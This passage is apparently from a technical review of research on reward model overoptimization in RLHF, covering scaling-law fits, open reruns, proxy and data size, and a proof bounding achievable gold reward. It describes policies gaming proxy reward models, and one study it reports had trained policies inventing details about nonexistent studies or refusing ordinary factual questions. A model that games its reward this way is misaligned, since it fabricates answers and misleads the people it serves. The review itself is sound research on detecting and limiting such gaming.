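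If the 2022 formula holds, a peak at 4 nats implies a β/α of 0.25, well above the 0.17 that Coste and colleagues needed. The formula would then predict a fall of only about 1.4% by 5 nats. A clearly visible drop would mean that the peak came earlier or that the formula doesn't fit. Yang and colleagues fitted no formula in their main analysis, so the curves don't show which explanation is right.

The ordinary Mistral proxy was one of those whose gold score stopped rising. This is surprising because the gold model was also a Mistral 7B model, and two models with the same base and size should be especially likely to have the same errors. However, the proxy trained on far less data than the gold model, which trained on all of Unified-Feedback, a large public preference collection. A difference in training data alone may therefore be enough to produce overoptimization.

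The same proxies did worse under PPO. With a Gemma 2B policy, the baseline gold scores began to fall early in training while the proxy scores rose. When Yang and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, most gold scores showed more severe overoptimization under both best-of-n and PPO. Coste and colleagues also found that noise makes the fall larger, but in this setting gold scores fell even without added noise.

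Two other comparisons are less informative about the shape of the curve. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used the same gold model and range of n, with two generations of Gemma 2B policies. As n grew, the ordinary proxy scored its chosen responses higher than the other two reward models scored theirs, but the gold model scored the ordinary proxy's choices lowest. This is evidence of a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but it does not establish that the gold score fell, since it could be the lowest of the three and still be rising.

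*APLOT* (2025), named after its training method, used Qwen2.5 policies with 3 and 7 billion parameters, proxies built on Llama 3.1 8B, and a 27-billion-parameter gold model. The gold score for its own proxy rose steadily over the whole range tested. The best-of-n formula also predicts a rise until the peak, so this result doesn't show whether the score would fall with further optimization. A small fall would also be difficult to detect with only 300 test prompts.

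Aouad and colleagues went further, to n = 8,192, with Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They wanted to know how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data, so they fitted a formula to the highest point on each curve and did not fit α or β. For any proxy whose β/α is below about 0.18, that point would be the last one measured, and taking more samples could raise the maximum further.

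Aouad and colleagues also used a different kind of noise, drawing each label from the Bradley–Terry formula using the gold model's scores rather than flipping labels at a fixed rate. This changed 33.6% of the labels, compared with 25% in the main experiments with flipped labels. But most of the changes affect responses with similar gold scores, since the formula rarely reverses a large difference. The proxy can also learn how strong a preference is from the frequency of each outcome, which it cannot do with clean labels. Changing a third of labels in this way may do less damage than flipping a quarter at random, so noise percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

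### A plateau under reinforcement learning

The most recent rerun, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), found that gold reward fell very little. It used policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families, and averaged the scores of two 8-billion-parameter gold models. Its labels were unusually clean because it left out pairs that the gold score could not separate. The best-of-n experiment stopped at n = 256, which is too small to show a fall unless β/α is large. The reinforcement learning runs went much further, with some comparisons reaching 64 nats.

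These runs used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. They covered all four pairings of a Qwen or Llama policy with a Qwen or Llama proxy. The proxy score rose steadily, while the gold score rose and then levelled off. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600, and the small drop afterwards was not statistically significant. Across all runs, the gold score fell from its peak by between 0 and 0.10 standard deviations.

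By the end of training, however, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, depending on the pair of models. This counts as overoptimization only under the broader definition that includes a plateau.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty in their training reward, which the main PPO runs in the 2022 study lacked. They cite a fall of 0.067 standard deviations in an exploratory run with a looser penalty, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with tighter ones. This evidence is weak because 0.067 is within the range of 0 to 0.10 that they report overall. A run with no penalty would be a better test.

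The penalty can't have stopped the policy, since the proxy score kept rising. Another possibility is that the runs ended near the top of a broad peak. Under the 2022 formula for PPO, a policy at r times the peak distance has r(1 − log r) times the peak gold score. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.35, the gold score peaks at 41 nats and has fallen only 3% by 64 nats. A 10% fall would require about 90 nats. Wang and colleagues did not fit the formula, and their plateau is consistent with both the formula and a curve that never falls.

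Behavior can also change greatly while the average gold score stays flat. The researchers asked the policies about 300 things that do not exist, such as studies, laws and companies. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen policy invented details in 83% of cases and the Llama policy in 95%. After training against the Qwen proxy, the rates were 97% and 100%. Training against the Llama proxy reduced them to 17% and 30%, but those policies also stopped answering many ordinary factual questions and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. The Qwen policy left 67% of these questions unanswered, and the Llama policy 98%.

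## Do the coefficients still change smoothly with reward-model size?

Nobody seems to have checked this with open models. The main open reruns that varied proxy size did not fit α or β at each size, though a small refit may exist in an appendix somewhere. Larger proxies appear to produce higher gold scores, as they did in 2022, but a higher score can come from a larger α, a smaller β or both. The evidence for a smooth logarithmic trend in the coefficients therefore still comes from the original GPT-3 experiments.

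### What happened with larger proxies

Coste and colleagues say the best-of-n trend across their three sizes of Pythia proxy is similar to the original one. They also compare final gold scores, with clean labels and with 25% of labels flipped, and treat the gains from ensembles as adding to those from larger reward models. They show their scores only in plots and don't report where each curve peaks.

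The PPO comparison is harder to interpret because the policy moved more slowly when the proxy was large. With equal steps, a large proxy might have looked better only because its policy had not gone as far past the peak in gold score. In the noisy-label comparison, the researchers therefore trained the 1.3-billion-parameter runs for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000. This reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee that the policies moved equally far, so comparing gold scores at the same KL would be fairer.

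One result from the same study suggests that large proxies still made serious errors. With noisy labels, the researchers compared single proxies with ensembles that averaged the scores of five. Under best-of-n, the ensemble's choice had the higher gold score on about 58% of prompts with 7-million and 44-million-parameter proxies, and on 72% with 1.3-billion-parameter ones. If larger proxies were more robust, an ensemble should have had less to correct. Perhaps the large proxies memorized more of the wrong labels during five passes over the data, or they may just have disagreed more with each other. The win rate also doesn't show how much the gold scores differed.

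Aouad and colleagues also used three sizes of proxy, from the Qwen3 family, but only to test whether their formula for the amount of preference data still fit, and it did. They plot the peak gain for every size without giving the values, and they don't claim that larger proxies reached higher peaks. They show full best-of-n curves only for the smallest proxy, so it's unclear whether the larger ones peaked later.

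The evidence about the height of the peak is clearer for generative reward models, which are language models that act as judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies judges that answer directly and judges that think first. It reports the best result of each run as an Elo rating, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins. In a regression on model size, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with 145 more Elo points for direct answers and 113 for thinking. On the standard Elo scale, those differences correspond to win rates of about 70% and 66%.

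This regression used 16 configurations to estimate six coefficients, and its typical error was 52 points. It also assumed that Elo changes with the logarithm of size, so it can't confirm that assumption. According to the paper, the slopes are neither measured effects of doubling size nor predictions for new models. Even a precise slope would describe only how the peak's height changes, and that height depends on both α and β.

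| Study | Proxy or judge sizes | Higher gold score with size? | Later peak with size? | α and β fitted by size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3M to 3B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coste and colleagues | 7M, 44M, 1.3B | Yes, by their description | Not reported | No |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | Plotted but not discussed | Not reported | No |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Several sizes | Yes, in a fitted regression | Not reported | No |

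### Why a higher score doesn't reveal the coefficients

A final best-of-n score is a single number, and the formula has two unknowns. At n = 12,500, where d is 2.90 and the KL divergence is 8.4 nats, the formula gives

R = 2.90α − 8.4β.

Suppose a small proxy has the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, and a larger proxy raises the final score from 1.22 to about 1.5. Very different coefficients could produce that improvement:

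| Proxy | α | β | Gold score at n = 12,500 | KL at peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.00 | 0.200 | 1.22 | 6.3 |
| Large, higher α only | 1.10 | 0.200 | 1.51 | 7.6 |
| Large, lower β only | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.50 | 9.0 |
| Large, both higher | 1.40 | 0.304 | 1.50 | 5.3 |

In the last row, the larger proxy has a higher β and an earlier peak but the same final score as in the two rows above. A chart of final scores could therefore agree with the original study even if the trend in β had reversed. Fitting the full curves would distinguish these cases if the measurements were precise enough.

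### Why three sizes are too few

Under a logarithmic trend, a coefficient equals a + b·log N, where N is the number of proxy parameters. Fitting a and b to three proxies leaves only one spare observation to test whether the relationship is logarithmic. The original laws were fitted to nine training runs, which leaves seven spare observations.

Other trends can also look almost identical over the available range. Suppose β is 0.25 for the 7-million-parameter proxy and falls by 0.03 with every tenfold increase in size. It would then be 0.226 at 44 million parameters and 0.182 at 1.3 billion. A power law through the same end points gives 0.224 at 44 million, a difference of about 1%. With three proxies, researchers could tell these trends apart only if they measured β more precisely than that.

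The choice between a logarithmic trend and a power law matters for much larger proxies. A logarithmic trend eventually takes β to zero, while under a power law β keeps shrinking without reaching zero, so every proxy still has a peak.

The Qwen3 proxies span an even narrower range of sizes, less than tenfold. With the same invented slope, β would change by only 0.025 from the smallest proxy to the largest.

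### Why β is hard to estimate before the peak

The best-of-n formula makes it possible to estimate how precisely an experiment can measure β. Changing α by Δα and β by Δβ changes the predicted gold score by

d(Δα − Δβ·d).

An increase in α can hide much of an increase in β. If Δα is about 0.83·Δβ·d_max, the old and new curves never differ by more than about 0.17·Δβ·K_max, where d_max is the largest distance tested and K_max is its square, the largest KL. An error of size ε in the gold scores can therefore leave β uncertain by about

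ε / (0.17·K_max).

With 1,000 test prompts, a reasonable standard error is 0.03, which makes β uncertain by about 0.02 at n = 12,500. This is nearly as large as the change expected between the 7-million and 44-million-parameter proxies in the example above. Stopping at n = 405 raises the uncertainty to 0.035, and going to n = 60,000 lowers it only to 0.017. Aouad and colleagues used 128 test prompts, so under the same assumptions the standard error would be about 0.09 and the uncertainty in β about 0.06.

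The same uncertainty does much more damage when the peak lies beyond the data. Take α = 1, and suppose the gold scores up to n = 12,500 could be wrong by 0.03:

- If β is 0.2, the true peak is at 6.3 nats, within the data. Curves that stay within the error have peaks between about 5.7 and 7 nats.
- If β is 0.1, the true peak is at 25 nats. Curves that fit equally well have peaks anywhere from about 19 to 36 nats.

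This makes the size trend especially hard to test. If larger proxies do have a lower β, their peaks come later, so the data constrain β least for the largest proxies, which matter most for deciding whether the trend continues.

The estimate is somewhat pessimistic for comparisons between proxies. When researchers score the same responses with every proxy, as Aouad and colleagues did, some of the random error affects all the curves alike and cancels out. Using several seeds per size also helps. An ordinary regression, however, would give error bars that are too narrow, because neighbouring points on a best-of-n curve share most of their samples. Resampling whole prompts and retraining proxies with new seeds would give more realistic error bars.

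### Has anyone tested the constant α for PPO?

No one seems to have used open models to test the single PPO α that Gao and colleagues used for every proxy size. Coste and colleagues ran PPO against all three sizes of proxy but didn't fit the curves. Aouad and colleagues reweighted a fixed pool of responses to approximate the best policy for a given KL penalty, instead of training policies with PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* refits the PPO formula with open models, but the methods it studies have no separate proxy whose size could change.

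A rough but fairly easy test of whether α is constant would be to compare policies optimized against small and large proxies at a KL of one nat, where the PPO formula reduces to α. If α is constant, their gold scores should be about the same. The formula may be unreliable at such a small KL, though. A better test would fit the early part of each curve twice, once with a shared α and once with a separate α for each proxy, and compare how well the two fits predict the rest of the curve.

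The choice between a shared and a separate α also affects β. At a KL of 41 nats, log d is about 1.86. If the true α for one proxy is 0.05 higher than the shared value, a fit that uses the shared value and matches the gold score at that KL will make β about 0.027 too low. With α = 1 and β = 0.35, that is an error of nearly 8%, which is enough to move the predicted PPO peak a long way. A smooth trend in β could therefore include some variation that is actually in α.

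### What the studies reported about their fits

Missing details make the original trends hard to check, even when no new experiments are needed. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most left out information needed to reproduce their results. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, and 17 released their measurements or trained models. The survey includes a checklist covering the formula, model training, data collection and fitting procedure.

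By that checklist, the original study did well on validation because it tested its laws on further data. It also reported its training settings and used 90 data points for each law. However, Li and colleagues found no description of the fitting method, the error it minimized or its starting values, and they list no released code, models or scores. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate α and β from the original measurements or put error bars on them.

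Some of these omissions matter less here than they would for other scaling laws. Li and colleagues refitted laws for language model pretraining, some with five coefficients, and got widely different answers depending on where the fitting algorithm started. The overoptimization formulas are linear in α and β, so ordinary least squares has a single best answer and needs no starting values. The choice of which error to minimize still matters. Fitting R/d instead of R, for example, increases the weight of a point at d = 0.5 relative to one at d = 3 by a factor of 36, which emphasizes the early rise over the fall.

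The two open reruns with several proxy sizes report much of their training setup, including model sizes, learning rates and the number of passes over the data. Coste and colleagues did not fit a law. Aouad and colleagues report the fit of their data formula and test it against three alternatives, but that formula contains neither α nor β. Publishing gold scores for every proxy and every n would let others fit the original formula without repeating the experiments.

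The learning rate is one of two checklist items that could directly affect a size trend. Coste and colleagues list a single rate for their reward models, which range from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In Li and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the best rate for a 12-million-parameter model was four times that for a 1-billion-parameter model. Reward model training may be less sensitive to the rate, and Aouad and colleagues found that a broad range of rates worked. Still, if a single rate suits large proxies better than small ones, part of the apparent effect of size comes from the training settings.

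Researchers can also count parameters with or without the input layer, which converts words into numbers. That layer accounts for most of the 7 million parameters in the smallest Pythia proxy. Without it, the smallest proxy has perhaps 1 million parameters and the 44-million-parameter proxy has about 18 million. The larger proxy is therefore about six times the size of the smaller one if the input layer is included, and well over ten times if it is excluded. A trend that looks straight with one count could curve with the other, and Li and colleagues couldn't find which count the 2022 study used.

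### Does a larger policy overoptimize more?

Gao and colleagues also varied policy size. They optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against two proxies, one with 12 million parameters and one with 3 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, although the researchers had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy faster. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies.

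One possible explanation is that the larger policy's responses vary less in quality. If every difference in gold score shrinks by the same factor, α and β both shrink by that factor. The gain becomes smaller, but the peak stays in the same place because its position depends only on the ratio of the coefficients. This explanation fits the first two findings but fits the third less well, because the proxy–gold gap should shrink too if the proxy scores also become less spread out.

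Two policies can't establish a trend, and the researchers listed a fuller study of policy size as future work. Open reruns with a separate reward model have added little evidence. Coste and colleagues used only one policy size, as did Aouad and colleagues. *APLOT* used two, but the gold score for its own proxy never peaked, so there were no peaks to compare.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* did vary policy size. Each doubling was associated with a peak Elo rating 186 points higher when the judge answered directly and 113 points higher when it reasoned first. These ratings measure the trained policy, so they include any advantage the larger policy had before optimization. They agree with the unsurprising part of the original result, that larger policies end up better. Testing the rest of that result would require each policy's gain over its starting point and the KL at which its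 gold score peaked.

### Can validation loss or accuracy predict overoptimization?

Developers would not need a separate trend for every proxy size if a simple test could show how robust a reward model is. Validation loss could be such a test. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that a small proxy trained on a lot of data and a large proxy trained on less data are equally robust when their validation losses are equal, but they had only weak evidence for this, from a plot of loss against the gold score at n = 1,000.

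That plot tests only part of the hypothesis. At n = 1,000 the KL is 5.9 nats, which may be before the peak for many proxies, so two proxies with equal scores there could still behave differently at higher KL. Most of the points also average over several seeds, which hides differences between proxies of the same size trained on the same data.

Validation loss failed to predict those differences between seeds in the five 44-million-parameter proxies that Coste and colleagues trained. The two results are compatible because validation loss could distinguish a good combination of size and data from a bad one without identifying the best of five nearly identical proxies. But the differences between seeds also matter to a developer about to optimize against one particular reward model.

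Validation loss is likely to miss the relevant errors because held-out comparisons usually contain ordinary responses from the reference policy, while best-of-1,000 selects responses from roughly the top 0.1% by proxy score. In a validation set of 10,000 random pairs, about 20 will include a response from that top group. A proxy could be wrong about nearly all of those responses and still have almost the same overall loss. PPO makes the problem worse because it can produce responses that the reference policy would almost never write.

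Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model picks the preferred response, has the same weakness. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of policies trained with the reward model. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of different quality, and the method of measuring accuracy significantly affected how well it predicted policy performance. The paper also concluded that accuracy alone may not fully reflect overoptimization.

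Two proxies could each be right 70% of the time but make different kinds of mistakes. One might make its mistakes on pairs of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong response does little harm. The other might be reliable on ordinary text but give very high scores to long, repetitive answers, and optimization would lead to those answers much more quickly. A more useful test would therefore include responses from policies already optimized against a reward model, with fresh labels from the gold model or from people.

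## How does the curve depend on the amount of preference data?

More preference data raises the gold score a policy can reach, but only slowly. In the most detailed open experiment, the peak gold score grew roughly with either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the square root of that logarithm. The two fit the results almost equally well. No study seems to have found a clean rule for how α and β change with the amount of data.

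### What the original study left open

Gao and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons for a 12-million-parameter proxy under both best-of-n and PPO. For best-of-n they also tried every combination of proxy size and dataset size. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, and the paper contains no formula relating them to dataset size.

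With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them hardly raised the gold score. Above that threshold, all the proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to reach the threshold, although the researchers note that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be specific to their setup.

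A small dataset also means fewer training steps, so the threshold could have come from too little training rather than too little data. To check, the researchers compared proxies trained for one pass over 2,000 preference pairs, four passes over the same 2,000, and one pass over 8,000. A proxy that gives every response the same score has a validation loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

| Training data | Passes | Validation loss |
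|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

Three extra passes lowered the loss by 0.002 and left the gold score unchanged. The same number of steps on new comparisons lowered the loss by 0.031 and raised the gold score substantially. The researchers chose these dataset sizes because they lie on either side of the sharp improvement, so the result may not apply to a proxy that has already learned a lot.

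Coste and colleagues found the same general trend in their open rerun. They also plotted final gold scores against dataset size, with clean labels and with 25% of labels flipped, and treated the benefit of ensembles as additional to that of more data. Because they varied the amount of data for only one proxy size, their results can't show whether larger proxies need fewer comparisons before they start to improve.

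### A formula for data and KL together

Aouad and colleagues proposed the first explicit law for the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the policy may have from the reference policy, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly like

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of K and log M limits the gain. With plenty of data, the policy gains more by moving further from the reference policy. Once K exceeds log M, moving further helps only if the developer also collects more comparisons.

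The formula comes from the same simplified model as the σ√(2K) limit, in which gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean μ. A prompt makes each response in a large pool suitable with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs of responses to compare, without knowing their rewards or which prompt will come up. The policy then sees the comparison results and which responses are suitable, and picks a suitable one. The reference policy picks without knowing anything about the rewards, so it scores μ on average.

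In this model, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit from the KL divergence and another from the amount of data.

**The limit from KL.** Let X be the gold reward of the chosen response minus μ, and let Δ be the average of X under the optimized policy.

1. The reference policy ignores rewards, so under that policy X is normal with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, the average of e^(tX) is then at most e^(t²σ²/2).
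2. A standard inequality connects averages under two distributions. The average of any quantity f under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy.
3. Setting f = tX gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This is true for every t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. Each term then equals σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K).

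**The limit from data.** This argument counts the responses that the comparisons could tell the policy anything about.

1. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM suit the prompt on average.
2. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The policy therefore cannot do better than choosing the best suitable response among those compared. Let Z be how far that response's reward exceeds μ, or zero if none of them exceeds it.
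4. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials. The average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2), which is no larger than (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).
5. Since e^(t · average of Z) can't exceed the average of e^(tZ), taking logarithms shows that t times the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. This has the same form as step 3 of the KL argument, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

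The logarithm makes the limit grow slowly with more data, since the best of many normal draws is only slightly better than the best of a few. If every response suits every prompt, so that p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The data limit would be the same even if training used the exact gold reward of every response in the dataset, since step 3 already lets the policy choose the best one. Real comparisons carry less information than exact rewards, so it isn't obvious that any policy can come close to the limit.

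Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that comes close to the upper limit. They use the M comparisons to rank about √(2M) responses completely, by comparing every pair. 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses. The policy draws about e^K of the suitable ranked responses at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks the highest-ranked. This is close to best-of-n sampling with n = e^K, and its KL divergence stays within K. For large M and K, its gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). This is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit, because log √M is half of log M.

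### How far should a developer optimize?

The theorem implies that the KL budget should grow like log M. Stopping earlier wastes some of the data, and going further risks overoptimization with no compensating gain. If K rises one-for-one with log M, each tenfold increase in data justifies another 2.3 nats. The construction with complete rankings would justify half that, about 1.15 nats.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so if K = log(pM), the number of samples n should be proportional to the number of comparisons. The theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality, because p has no direct counterpart in a real dataset. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough measure of how well preferences learned on some prompts carry over to others.

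### The experiment

The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They sampled 600 responses to each prompt from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and divided them into 300 pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons in total. Smaller datasets used only some of the prompts.

They trained the Qwen3 proxies for one pass, then used 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts to find each proxy's peak gold score under best-of-n. They fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks, using ten dataset sizes M between 600 and 300,000 and four candidate functions f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak scores that each fit accounts for. "Reweighting" is a second way of optimizing against the proxy, in which high-scoring responses in the fixed pool get more weight.

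| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Clean | Reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
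| 4B | Clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With clean labels, √log M also had the highest R² for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy (0.989 with both methods) and for the 4-billion-parameter proxy under best-of-n (0.972). The 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract covers only the clean labels, and the range with noisy labels is about 95% to 96%.

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, and most of the improvement evidently came early. A fit in √M would reach half of the total improvement at 82,000 comparisons, while a fit in log M reaches it at about 13,000 and a fit in √log M at about 10,000.

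### Is it log M or its square root?

The evidence for the square root is much weaker, because √log M is nearly a linear function of log M over this range. Even if the peaks followed √log M exactly, with no measurement error, a fit in log M would have an R² of about 0.998. The expected difference in R² is therefore at most about 0.002, which is the difference in the table's first row.

Measurement error makes the comparison even harder. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels, the scatter around the fitted line implies that the two hypotheses are only about 1.5 standard errors apart, if the errors in the ten points are independent. The researchers' own tests also show no significant difference between the hypotheses for this proxy (adjusted p = 1.0). With noisy labels, log M fits it slightly better, but again not significantly.

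The evidence for √log M is clearer with the larger proxies. With clean labels, the tests showed that √log M fit better than log M for both larger sizes and both methods. But some of these differences in R² are larger than 0.002, which suggests that the peak scores may level off even faster than √log M does.

Stopping at n = 8,192 might explain this. If more data moves the peak to a higher KL, the recorded maximum could be too low for some of the best proxies. The error would be greatest for the largest datasets, which would make the curve look flatter than it is and favor √log M over log M. It would also affect larger proxies most if their peaks come later, as they did in the 2022 study.

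The choice between the √log M and log M fits hardly matters for planning at these scales. If the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is one unit, extrapolating to 3 million gives a total improvement over 600 comparisons of 1.30 units with √log M and 1.37 with log M. Even at a billion comparisons, the totals are 2.0 and 2.3.

### Small datasets and noisy labels

The law has no threshold like the one near 2,000 comparisons in the 2022 study, and with clean labels the open results don't seem to have one either. Two or three of the ten models were trained on about 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If the three with the least data had learned nothing and the rest had improved steadily, the R² for √log M would have been about 0.96 instead of 0.992.

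Newer pretrained models may need fewer examples to start learning preferences. The result for the smallest dataset is somewhat doubtful, however, because each training batch contained 600 comparisons, so the model with M = 600 received a single update and the one with M = 300,000 received 500. Some of the improvement at the low end could come from extra training steps. The ten models also appear to be successive checkpoints from one training run, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a different seed or order of prompts.

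A slow start is more plausible with noisy labels. The fits were looser with the Bradley–Terry labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the proxy needs more comparisons before the noise averages out. A delayed start could also explain why log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy, since it makes growth look flatter at first and steeper later.

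Their theorem for noisy labels has the same upper limit as the one for clean labels. To come close to that limit, they again compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, then score each response by the share of its comparisons it wins. With 774 responses, each is compared 773 times, so random errors typically change this share by less than two percentage points. As M grows, the gold reward lost by relying on these scores approaches zero.

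The proof gives only a weak guarantee of how quickly this happens. If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the gold rewards, the proof's bound on the loss falls below one standard deviation only after about 10⁷⁰ comparisons. Actual losses should be far smaller than the bound, but evidence about the effect of noise at realistic dataset sizes has to come from experiments.

### What counts as more data?

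In the open experiment, every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the total number of comparisons, M, rose in proportion to the number of prompts, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The curve therefore describes the effect of adding prompts as much as the effect of adding comparisons, and it doesn't show what would happen if a developer collected more comparisons on the same prompts.

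The effect of more data probably depends on whether it adds new prompts or more responses to existing ones. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models based on the open model GLM4-9B on a mixture of chat, mathematics and programming data. More training data improved best-of-n results, and adding prompts helped more than adding responses to existing prompts. They measured performance on benchmarks rather than with a gold model, so their results can't be placed on the same curve. But the results suggest that extra comparisons on old prompts would help less than the fitted law predicts.

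This also complicates comparisons between studies. Coste and colleagues used one pair of responses per prompt, so their 46,000 comparisons covered 46,000 prompts. The same number in the Qwen3 experiment would cover about 153 prompts. A threshold or slope measured in comparisons could differ between the two setups even if the reward models learned equally well from each prompt.

The pairs in the experiment also differ from those in the theorem's construction, because each training response appeared in only one pair. If rewards were independent, a policy could learn at most which response won each pair, and a winner is on average only 0.56σ better than a random response. More pairs would provide more winners without making any of them better, so the gain would never exceed 0.56σ. The test responses were also new, and in the model the comparisons carry no information about responses outside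 the dataset.

The improvement must therefore come from generalization: the proxy learns what good responses have in common and uses this to score new ones. The theorem accounts for generalization only through p, and its independence assumption excludes the rest. Each "response" in the model could instead represent a type of response that recurs across prompts, but nobody knows how many types there are or how often the dataset compares them. The fits are stronger evidence for slow growth with data than for this explanation of it.

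The gold scores weren't normally distributed either. Aouad and colleagues examined four test prompts, and the scores for all of them had a longer tail on the low side, most clearly for a creative writing prompt. A shorter upper tail means that the best of many responses is less exceptional than the normal model predicts. The researchers take the good fit as a sign that the law doesn't need exactly normal rewards, though the fit could also be good because many different curves fit ten points over this range.

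### The height of the peak and the decline after it

The √log M law describes how high the gold score can go, but not the fall that follows. The theorem doesn't include that fall either, because its limit rises as K increases and then stays level.

Overoptimization does not appear in the theorem because the theorem assumes an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. On average, this proxy's scores match the gold scores for whatever responses the policy chooses. A trained reward model's scores are not guaranteed to do so, especially on unfamiliar text.

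The law's implications for α and β follow from combining it with the 2022 formula for best-of-n, in which the height of the peak divided by its distance is α/2. If the KL at the peak grows like log M, the distance grows like √log M. If the height also grows like √log M, the ratio stays constant, so α would not depend on the amount of data and β would fall in proportion to 1/√log M. Going from 2,000 comparisons to 90,000 would then lower β by about 18%.

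This prediction is unlikely to hold for small datasets, because a proxy that has learned little should choose worse responses even at small n, which would lower α. The irregular coefficients in the 2022 study also give no particular reason to expect such a simple rule. Aouad and colleagues could test it with the gold scores they computed over a range of n for each proxy. They plot full curves for four dataset sizes but don't report a relationship between M and the KL at the peak, so their advice about setting the KL budget is based on the theorem.

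### Trained policies and new comparisons

Reweighting is a limited test of whether the law extends to reinforcement learning, because it uses only the same 8,192 responses as best-of-n. Its KL divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and at that point it always returns the response with the highest proxy score. The close agreement between the two methods is therefore unsurprising and may not extend to PPO, which isn't limited to a fixed set of responses.

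Hou and colleagues found that PPO improved performance on reasoning tasks considerably less than best-of-n did. A better reward model may therefore raise the best-of-n peak without helping a trained policy as much.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) directly measured how the performance of trained policies depended on the amount of preference data. They used 9-billion-parameter Gemma models for the policy and proxy, and a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate human choices. Their standard method collected up to 200,000 choices between responses from the starting policy and trained a reward model on them. It then optimized the policy against that reward model and kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate on test prompts. Like the Qwen3 experiment, this approximately measures the curve's peak.

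Their main result is that the timing of data collection matters. Their online method collected comparisons between the current policy's responses and updated the reward model and policy as it went. With added techniques for choosing informative pairs, it needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the standard method's performance at 200,000. They also project that a million online comparisons would match a billion collected in advance, but this extrapolates the standard method's curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset they tested.

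The √log M law doesn't cover this kind of improvement because it is based on the assumption that an untested response is always average, no matter how it is chosen. In practice, a policy that has already improved writes better responses, and comparing those teaches the reward model about text that further optimization is likely to produce. Online training is also risky, since each new batch of data brings more optimization. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods eventually collapsed, and they prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

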